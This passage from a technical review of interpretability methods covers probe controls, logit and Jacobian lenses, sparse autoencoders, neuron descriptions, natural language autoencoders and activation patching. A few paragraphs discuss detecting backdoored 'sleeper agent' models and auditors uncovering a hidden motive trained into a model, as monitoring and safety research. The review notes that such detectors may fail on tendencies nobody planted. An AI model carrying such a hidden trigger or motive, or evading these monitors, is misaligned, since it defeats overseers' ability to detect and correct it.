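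50% + 2.03 × 3.5 = about 57%

from a model with no information to find. Taken alone, 57% on 200 items looks significant (p is about 0.03 in a one-sided test).

Real layers aren't independent, because each block adds to the same residual stream and neighbouring states are similar. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected best score would be about 53%. The true correlation is usually unknown, so we can't subtract a fixed correction. Trying several tokens and modules makes a high score by luck more likely. Testing the eight places that Odonnat and colleagues compared in each of 28 blocks gives 224 chances for a lucky score in Qwen3-1.7B alone.

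Choo and colleagues avoided selection bias by choosing layers on validation data. When there are too few examples for a separate validation set, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure many times with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, to see how high the best score gets by chance. Kazei reports the best of 29 layers and warns that this selection biases margins within a couple of points of zero.

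### Random labels

Training a probe on shuffled labels also shows how much of its score comes from the probe itself. If each example's label is random, the probe should get about 50% on held-out data. A higher score usually means that the test set contains copies of training examples or that someone chose the layer using the test data.

A control task is a harder version of the same idea, which Hai and Li credit to a 2019 paper by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. Each word, name or topic gets one random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Memorising now pays off, because a probe that has learned to associate "plumber" with label 1 will be right when "plumber" turns up again in the test set. The measure is

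selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may have done little more than learn a list.

One of Hai and Li's own results would benefit from this control. They trained probes on sentences mentioning 16 occupations to separate those stereotyped as male from those stereotyped as female, and the AUC was 1.000 in all six models they tested. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Their splits kept each combination of occupation and sentence frame together, but the same occupation could still appear in training and test data in different frames. With only 16 occupations, a probe might have scored perfectly on random labels too. More convincingly, probes trained only on sentences with explicit markers, such as "man"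 and "woman", separated the two groups of occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87.

### What the words alone give away

A control with random labels won't detect a probe that has found a real but trivial pattern. Hidden states contain information about the words in the prompt, and some words occur more often with certain labels. To measure how much this helps, a text-only baseline trains a classifier on the same examples and splits but gives it only the text.

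In an invented example, a probe on a Qwen model detects complaints among customer emails with 86% accuracy. It scores 58% on a control task that gives each product name a random label. Selectivity is 28 points, so the probe isn't just relying on memorised product names. But a classifier that only counts words, such as "refund" and "broken", scores 81%, so the hidden states add only 5 points.

The test must be large enough to distinguish those 5 points from sampling noise. Suppose that, out of 200 emails, the probe is right and the word counter wrong on 20, and the reverse is true on 10. By the paired formula given earlier, the standard error is 2.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3, which includes zero. With 1,000 emails and the same proportions, the interval runs from 2.6 to 7.4. A paper that compared 86% with a coin toss would report a 36-point effect, most of which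 the word counter achieves without using Qwen.

In the study by Choo and colleagues, the probes on the four models got all three labels right on 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, compared with 86.0% for the strongest text baseline. The team also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but the request already gives the number it asks for. On these requests, the Llama probes fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and the best text baseline fell to 38.6%. The hidden states therefore contain information that the baselines miss, but the probes also relied heavily on surface cues. The probes were best at predicting whether a request changes the world, but the labelling rule for this depends on the verb, so they may only need to recognise verbs.

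Kazei's work on confabulation, meaning confident wrong answers, shows how much a strong baseline can change a conclusion. Qwen3-1.7B is more often right about well-known facts than about events after its training data ends, so a probe could predict whether an answer is correct just by detecting a recent year in the question. Kazei added obscure older questions, which the model often gets wrong, to break the link between recent dates and wrong answers. Each probe had to beat the best of four baselines, which used the question's words, its length and similar features, its subject area, and its expected difficulty.

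The hidden state added 2.4 points when predicting whether an answer would be correct, which is within the noise. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. It helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate, with the 7.4-point margin mentioned earlier. All the refusals were to questions about recent events. When Kazei compared them only with wrong answers to other such questions, the margin rose to 9.6 points.

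Refusals are unsurprisingly easier to predict, because the model produces the refusal itself and something in its state has to differ before the first word appears. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, and the model need not represent that anywhere. Nearly all the refusals also opened with the same phrase about a knowledge cutoff, so the refusal probe may mostly be detecting the first word of the answer. The labels are also a weakness, because Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. Kazei checked them against a stronger model with web search. The stronger model was stricter but agreed fairly well, and the margins over the word-based baseline stayed positive with its labels.

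### A model with random weights

A text-only baseline can be unfairly weak because word counts represent a prompt crudely. Another control keeps the model's architecture but replaces its trained weights with random ones. The untrained model's hidden states still contain a scrambled version of the input, which a probe can often use. Only the improvement over this control is evidence that training gave the model something useful.

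The control matters a great deal in a study of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as muscle signals. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models recordings from six datasets, as digits, plots or both, and asked them to classify each one. They also trained probes on the hidden states that the same prompts produced. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the datasets.

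| Digits and plot together | Prompting | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Random weights | – | 0.58 |

Probes on the frozen states clearly outperformed the models' written answers, which did no better than guessing. The paper concludes that prompting makes these models look worse at the task than they are. But a probe on a model with random weights scored 0.58, so training accounts for only 0.03 to 0.09 of the probes' scores. With digits alone, the probes on Llama and Mistral scored about the same as the one on the random model, and only the probe on Qwen scored clearly higher (0.63 against 0.57).

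The difference was much bigger with plots alone, where the trained models scored about 0.6 to 0.7 and the random one scored 0.17. This may be due more to the control than to the trained models. On each of the six datasets, the random model's score with plots equals the score from always choosing the most common class, so its image features apparently contained nothing the probe could use. A random network that preserved more of the image might have scored much closer to the trained models.

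### Is probing a fair comparison with prompting?

Choo and colleagues also asked each model to classify the requests in words, after giving it the definitions and four examples. Llama got all three labels right on 68.0% of requests, 26 points below its probes. Across the four models, this gap ranged from 25 to 38 points. On 29.6% of requests, Llama's probes got all three labels right but its written classification didn't, a pattern the team calls "structured but silent". The reverse happened on 3.6%.

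The probes had a large advantage, though, because they learned from 1,600 labelled examples and the prompt contained four. Some of what they learned must have been the conventions of this labelling scheme. The best text baseline learned from the same 1,600 examples and scored 86.0% without any access to Llama. That is 18 points better than Llama's written classification, so the extra examples could explain about 18 points of the probes' 26-point lead. The remaining 8 points are better evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the written answers.

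A fairer comparison would give the prompt many more examples, or limit the probe to a handful. Until someone does that, a gap between a probe and a prompt is mainly a reason to try other prompts. It is weak evidence that a model "knows" something it can't express, and Choo and colleagues accept that other prompts or further training might get the model to produce the same labels.

### When the format is the label

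In some datasets, the label always occurs together with something trivial, so no control can separate the two. Sahoo and colleagues deliberately built such a dataset to show how misleading it can be. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one meant to test deduction, one induction and one abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A plot of the states showed three neat clusters, which could easily be mistaken for a discovery about how Qwen reasons.

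But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the labels "deductive" and "from LogiQA" applied to the same questions. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject, and one has two answer options per question, while the others have four.

The team then tried to remove the format from the hidden states. They fitted a regression that predicted each state from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the response, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, or chance. But because the benchmark's name is the label, the subtraction was bound to remove any linear trace of the reasoning type too. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the method may have removed genuine signal, yet they treat the result as proof that format explains the whole separation.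 We can't determine from these data whether it does or whether reasoning type also contributes.

Something probably also went wrong in one of the smaller checks. A classifier given only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%, but it should be able to reach 67% by identifying every two-option question and guessing between the other two benchmarks for the rest.

The solution is better data, such as examples of different types of reasoning from one benchmark and in one format. Choo and colleagues apply the same principle by including every class in every scenario. An easier check is to train the probe on one set of templates and test it on another, written by someone else if possible. A probe that depends on a particular phrase or layout will fail on the new prompts.

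Kazei trained a probe for correct answers on one of three question sets and tested it on the others without refitting. The Llama 3.2 3B probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, but for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B the advantage collapsed. The Qwen probe had found something that predicted correctness within one set of questions, which should not be taken for a general signal of correctness.

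New wording can also weaken a signal while barely lowering the AUC. When Hai and Li replaced their templates with paraphrases, the gap between male and female sentences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shrank from 8.3 to 2.8 times the spread within each group, but the AUC only fell from 1.000 to 0.984. The AUC shows little of the change because both values are close to its maximum of 1.

### When finding nothing means something

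Hai and Li mainly study the opposite case, in which a probe finds little or nothing. An auditor might get an AUC of 0.55 for gender because the model barely represents it, but equally because the test is too small or the texts rarely mention gender.

One study probed six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute gave an AUC of 1.000. Reducing the share of sentences with a marker to 30%, with no other change, lowered the AUC to between 0.67 and 0.73.

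The size of this drop follows from simple counting. Let α be the share of texts with a marker, and suppose the markers are so clear that the probe always ranks a marked text correctly against any text of the other class. It can then fail only when both texts in a pair are unmarked, which happens with probability (1 − α)², and in that case it is right half the time. The best possible AUC is therefore

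AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2.

For α = 0.3, the limit is 0.755. The measured values are slightly lower because a probe trained on 300 sentences isn't perfect. Hai and Li also prove that, under their model of the data, no other kind of classifier can exceed this limit. An AUC of 0.7 can therefore mean that the attribute is perfectly decodable wherever it occurs.

The same framework gives the number of test examples needed before a null result is informative. With equal classes and n test examples, an uninformative probe has an AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of A with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs roughly

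n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (3 × (A − 0.5)²).

A test needs about 206 examples to detect an AUC of 0.60, 824 for 0.55 and more than 5,000 for 0.52. If only one text in twenty has a gender marker, the best possible AUC is 0.549, and the test needs about 870 texts even when the markers are unmistakable. With 100 test sentences, an AUC of 0.55 is less than one standard error above chance, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the model represents gender weakly, strongly or not at all.

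These numbers are minimums, calculated for a single held-out test set and the best possible probe. A probe trained on limited data does worse. In Hai and Li's simulations, learned probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the share of marked texts that the theory predicts, which is equivalent to needing four to six times as many examples.

Many studies use cross-validation, which puts each example in the test set once. Because the training sets overlap, the AUC varies more than the formula allows for. Hai and Li recommend multiplying the standard error by 1.4, which nearly doubles the required n. Repeating the split with different random seeds doesn't add data. When Hai and Li treated five such repeats as independent, they got a false positive on pure noise 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

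A more flexible probe is unlikely to improve a weak result. In 72 comparisons on real models with 300 sentences each, a small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC only four times, and a kernel classifier never did. With so few examples, the extra flexibility mostly led to overfitting.

A null result is worth reporting when the test was large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter and the probe covered several layers and positions. It also helps to run the same procedure on a property that the states certainly contain, such as the topic of the prompt. If the probe can't detect that either, the procedure is at fault. Even a well-designed test can show only that there was no detectable linear signal above a certain size in these states for these texts. The information could still be elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

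### Decodable is not the same as used

If a probe passes every control, the property can be decoded from the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Each block adds to the residual stream, and much of what earlier blocks added stays there whether or not a later block uses it. A probe can therefore find a direction that no attention head or MLP responds to.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, accepts probing as a way to establish that information is present, compare layers and suggest hypotheses. It rejects probing as evidence that a model uses the information, and advises against judging a model's safety from probe results. To show use, a researcher has to change the hidden state during a run and see whether the output changes. Choo and colleagues didn't do this, so their results don't show whether Llama relies on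 the decoded labels when it chooses a tool.

Probes are equally poor at showing where information is. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that picks out a few neurons linked to made-up answers, using a probe whose regularisation sets most weights to exactly zero. Out of 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, it selected 8 for one set of biomedical questions, and the resulting probe had an AUC of 0.97. The probe predicted well, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Across three question sets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had left out. When the team changed the form of regularisation, at most a quarter of the selected neurons remained among the top ones.

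A monitor that flags dangerous behaviour has to predict it accurately, but it can work even if the direction it uses plays no part in causing the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. The detector was the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of short dialogues, one in which the assistant says yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says no. The dialogues contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector picked out triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99. One explanation is that the trigger changes the hidden states so much that many different directions would have worked. A dangerous tendency that nobody planted might change them much less.

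## Translating hidden states into words and features

A linear probe can only find a property that the researcher labelled in advance. Other methods translate a hidden state into a list of words, a set of features or a written description without such labels, so they can find properties nobody was looking for. Their mistakes are harder to notice because there is usually no set of correct answers to test them against.

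### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the model's last two operations, the final normalisation and the output matrix, and applies them to a vector from a middle layer. For the prompt "The capital of France is" in Qwen3-1.7B, the steps are:

1. Record the residual stream at "is" after one of the 28 blocks, such as block 20.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it.
3. Take its dot product with every row of the output matrix.
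4. Sort the scores and read the top few tokens.

If "Paris" ranks near the top, the state already points towards the answer with eight blocks still to run. Repeating the steps at every layer shows roughly where the answer emerges. The method needs no training, but some stored states, such as the last one in Kazei's data, are already normalised, and normalising them again distorts the reading.

Early layers often give misleading results because the output matrix is suited to vectors that leave the last block. Before the first block, the vector at "is" is the embedding of "is", and since Qwen3-1.7B reuses its embedding matrix for output, the top token there will probably be "is". In slightly later layers, the list may consist of unrelated word fragments. Some token always ranks first, even when the scores are meaningless, so the top token alone doesn't show that the model has made a first guess.

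A toy model shows how the logit lens can go wrong. Suppose each hidden state is a pair of numbers, and the output matrix scores "is" by the first number and "Paris" by the second. One layer remains, and it adds three times the first number to the second. That layer turns the state (1, 0) into (1, 3), so the model outputs "Paris". The logit lens skips the layer and applies the output matrix directly to (1, 0), so it returns "is".

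The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a linear map for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. But the map can learn to predict the answer from related information in the state before the model has computed it. A researcher might then wrongly report that the model had computed the answer by layer 12.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic introduced another correction in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to a middle layer affects the last layer. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. The team averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and over the current position t and all later positions t′:

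J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's output matrix. In the toy model, J turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), so the lens correctly returns "Paris". Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. Real layers aren't linear, so J is only an average approximation.

The J-lens requires no training, but computing it takes a lot of computation. For Qwen3-1.7B, J has 2,048 × 2,048 entries per layer. The direct method needs 2,048 backward passes per prompt, each covering every layer, or about two million passes for 1,000 prompts. Once J is computed, each reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

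Because J includes effects on later positions, the lens can pick up words that the model isn't about to output. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number was in the output. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the rest of "crookedly".

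The team also tested whether these directions affect which item the model names. They asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced that item's vector with another item's. When they swapped only the part of the vector that a few J-lens directions could express, the new item appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, had this effect in 5% of trials, although the remainder held about 93% of the vector's variance. The J-lens therefore seems good at finding what a model can put into words, but it misses most of what a hidden state contains. It also covers only concepts that can be written as a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

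Those experiments used Claude models. The website Neuronpedia now hosts ready-made J-lenses for open models. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside commentary, calls the method "a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens". The evidence from small models is still limited. In *J-space, open models*, Elie fitted J-lenses to several, including Qwen3-1.7B, but describes the project as "vibe coded", with an AI agent running most of the experiments.

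In Qwen3-1.7B, the lens directions fell into an input block, a long middle block and a short output block, much as Anthropic's account predicts. Two separate fits of the same model had a similarity of about 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for different models at matching depths. The lens is therefore highly repeatable, although it changes with the text used to compute it.

In one of Elie's results, a measurement artefact looked like a property of the model. With 128-token texts, the effect of a change to a middle layer seemed to plateau and persist over long distances, as a working memory might. In the Qwen model, the effect 96 tokens later was 0.56 times the effect 12 tokens later. With 4,096-token texts, this ratio fell to 0.26 and the plateau disappeared. In the short texts, only the earliest tokens have another token 96 places after them, and those early positions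 behave differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary. It assumes that a hidden state is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, each standing for something like "legal language" or "a word in French". An encoder turns the state x into feature strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the state:

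z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The function f sets negative values to zero. The loss penalises poor reconstruction and, through λ, the use of too many features. Some versions drop the λ penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

Even for a small model, an SAE can be large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 131,072 features each on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each feature has 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights, so an SAE for that one layer has about 1.07 billion weights. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, using 500 million tokens of text.

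Researchers can sometimes use an existing SAE instead of training one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a ready-made SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* took features from one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Korznikov and colleagues also planned to release theirs. An SAE fits one place in one model, so its layer, position within the block and model version (base or instruct) are worth checking.

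The features of a trained SAE have numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher usually collects the passages where it is most active and has a language model write an explanation. The researcher then tests the explanation by having a model use it to predict where the feature is active.

A feature can mislead even if its name is reasonable. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes "feature absorption". A feature might be active on nearly every word that starts with S but skip a few, because the features for those words already include the first letter. Training encourages this because the SAE then needs one fewer active feature on those words. Someone reading the features could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of those words, when the gap is only in the SAE.

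### SAEs on a transformer that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good explanations of an SAE's features mean that the SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether words marked in a text had activated the feature.

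The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. They were near chance only for a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. As with probes, the scores are similar because a random network still represents different words differently. An SAE can assign a feature to "Tuesday", and the explanation "the word Tuesday" will predict it perfectly. That explanation is correct, but it describes the input text and not what the model learned in training.

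Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed in how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models each feature stayed tied to one or a few. They argue that a high average explanation score can't show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, but they explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

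In response, *SAEBench* ran a similar experiment on Pythia-1B. Explanation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model than for the random one, but most tests that used human-chosen labels separated the two clearly. These tests included sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few SAE features, and spurious correlation removal, which deletes features to make a classifier ignore an irrelevant cue. A third test, targeted probe perturbation, favoured the random model.

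This reply is weaker than it appears. Chanin later audited the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that nobody should use spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation to evaluate SAEs. That leaves sparse probing, but an ordinary probe on the full hidden states was already 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. Much of the difference in sparse probing results therefore comes from the models themselves, and is little evidence that the SAE found the right features.

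Korznikov and colleagues tested that more directly by keeping the model trained and restricting the SAE. In one version the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, in another the encoder's did, and in a third the decoder's could move only slightly. Averages for these restricted SAEs came close to those for normal ones:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
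| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version's directions could change more than slightly. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction within that limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This version could therefore learn quite a lot, so its good scores are weaker evidence against normal SAEs than they would be if its directions had stayed random.

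The team's results on artificial data are more damaging, because the true features were known. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one popular type of SAE reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, the type that keeps a fixed number of features, recovered 99.9%. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7% to 9%. Good reconstruction clearly doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features, though the choice of SAE matters a lot.

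Training a second SAE from a different random start gives another check. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also got high explanation scores, but their features didn't recur from one start to the next. Some features of trained models don't recur either, which *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites as a limit on using SAEs as a stand-in for the model. The problem is smaller for overall measurements. *At the Edge of Understanding* retrained its SAEs from three random starts and found that individual features differed but the main results barely changed. A second SAE is therefore much more important for a claim about a single feature than for one about thousands of features together.

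### Reading neurons directly

The model already has units of its own, so a researcher could describe those and skip the SAE. These units are the neurons, the entries of the widened vector inside each MLP. In Qwen and Llama models, one neuron's activation for an input x is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU is the MLP's smooth function and g and u are the neuron's weights in the two parallel matrices. Qwen3-1.7B has 172,032 neurons in total. Many researchers turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

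*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this view was too pessimistic. The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later ones used it. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

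AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. Using the descriptions, the model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, because random text rarely mentions the specific topic a neuron might respond to, such as Colorado. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

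This is a good reason to try neurons before training an SAE. Neurons are part of the downloaded model, so they don't depend on the random initialization of a separate tool. However, the neuron descriptions are most accurate for strong activations, and neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model may have more distinct functions than those in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) provides some evidence on smaller models. It looks for features in the raw numbers of a model's vectors without training anything. Its average detection score was 0.801 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for a copy with random weights. None of the 175 features it searched for reached the 0.75 threshold in the random copy of Qwen, but 11 did in the random copy of Mistral 7B. The method does well on this comparison with random weights, a test that explanation scores for SAEs tend to fail, although the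 control used only one set of random weights per model.

### Natural language autoencoders

Lists of tokens and features still need interpreting. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that writes several sentences about a hidden state. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of a token embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimises the average error

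L = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average state. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

Starting from plain copies doesn't work, because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer state as input and writes nonsense. So the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read roughly the same texts and write what a language model might be processing at the end of each. They kept the subject model frozen and trained both copies on these summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

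Nothing in the loss requires a description to be true, so the team tested accuracy separately on NLAs for three Claude models. On five tasks where they knew what the state should contain, such as a user's occupation, scores generally improved during training. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on classification for Claude Opus 4.6. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The FVE fell only a little, so the reconstructor was mostly using the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

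The team also edited descriptions and fed the changes back into the model. In one case, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the NLA's description mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The team replaced the rabbit references with mouse ones, rebuilt the state from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's original state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. These examples are strong evidence for the descriptions because they came from outside the NLA.

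NLAs also helped AI auditors find a hidden motive that a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had been trained to have, though most attempts still failed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

Many details in the descriptions are false. An NLA might correctly identify a text as Korean history and then name a book that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check these claims against the text, but it is much harder to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

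According to the paper and kitft's download page, *NLA Models*, trained NLAs are available for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B (layer 20), Gemma 3 12B (layer 32), Gemma 3 27B (layer 41) and Llama 3.3 70B (layer 53). The Qwen NLA is the obvious choice for work on small models. Making a new NLA takes a lot of compute; the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Using one is also slow, because Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens per hidden state. Describing every position of a 200-token prompt would therefore take about 100,000 tokens.

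The Qwen NLA deserves particular caution. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* retrained it with Anthropic's code and a fifth of the documents, once from normal summaries and once from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the two versions had almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 7.6% of the normal version's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the claims from the version trained on false summaries. Reinforcement learning had reduced the normal version's share from 21%.

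This is partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. When the experimenters kept only the paragraph about the last token, the FVE still reached 0.67. An NLA can therefore reconstruct a state well by quoting the last token and inventing the rest. Reinforcement learning gave some protection against arbitrary additions. When every starting summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 steps, because it used up space without helping the reconstruction.

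Agreement between two NLAs is somewhat more reassuring. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* used a linear map to pass 45 feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B to the verbaliser for Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma verbaliser's descriptions of these features were much closer to those of Qwen's own verbaliser than descriptions of random directions were. But both verbalisers were first trained on summaries by Claude, so they could share some errors.

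### What each tool has to learn first

The more a tool learns, the more of its output can come from somewhere other than the subject model.

| Tool | What someone has to fit | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | ignore early layers unless another method agrees |
| Tuned lens | a trained linear map per layer | compare with the logit lens or J-lens |
| J-lens | an average of gradients, without training | recompute it on different text |
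| SAE | an encoder and a decoder | train a second one from another random start |
| Neurons | nothing, but another model writes the descriptions | predict activations on new and similar text |
| NLA | two fine-tuned copies of the model | describe texts whose contents are known |

For SAEs and neuron descriptions, a copy of the subject model with random weights is also a good control. Heap and colleagues made such copies using only the trained weights, replacing each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In their experiments, SAEs on these copies behaved more like SAEs on the trained model than SAEs on Pythia's actual starting weights did, so these copies are a harder test to pass.

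## Testing causes by intervening while the model runs

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so researchers test this by changing hidden states during a run. A few lines of code, usually called a hook, overwrite some of the hidden-state values after a chosen block, and the run then continues with the stored weights unchanged.

### Patching one pair of prompts

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose a researcher gives Qwen3-1.7B the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They have the same number of tokens and differ in only one, so their positions line up. The measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

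1. In the clean run, the model processes the France prompt and the code saves every hidden state. The logit difference is +6.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Italy prompt. The difference is −4.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Italy prompt again, but after block 14 the code replaces the state at "Italy" with the saved state from "France". The remaining 14 blocks run as usual, and the difference is +3.5.

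The patch has recovered three quarters of the gap between the two runs:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75

Repeating the third step at other layers and positions shows where the information that separates the two prompts is:

| State copied after | at the country's name | at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| the embedding | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| block 14 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
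| block 18 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| block 28 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The top and bottom rows would look like this in any transformer, because the country's name is the only difference between the prompts before the first block, and only the vector at "is" affects the next token after the last block. The middle rows are the informative ones, and they suggest that much of the information moves to "is" between blocks 14 and 18.

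The table doesn't show whether the state at "is" contains the country or its capital. To test that, the researcher could copy the state into "The language of Italy is". If the model then answers "French", the state contained the country, and if it answers "Paris", the state contained the capital.

Barez and colleagues warn that the recovered share can fall below 0 or rise far above 1, especially when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If the logit difference is +0.2 in the clean run and −0.1 in the corrupted run, a patch that adds 0.6 gets a recovered share of 2. Averaging the shares over many prompt pairs lets a few such pairs dominate, so it is safer to average the logit differences first and then divide.

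A patch can also target something smaller than a whole hidden state, such as the output of one attention head or the connection between two components. Qwen3-1.7B has 448 heads, so patching each one on one pair takes 448 runs. A common shortcut estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the measure. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimates are reliable only if effects grow in proportion to the change in activation, so the largest estimated effects are worth confirming with real patches.

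### Restoring and breaking

The example above restores a clean state in a corrupted run, which tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back. Putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary, and the two tests can give different results.

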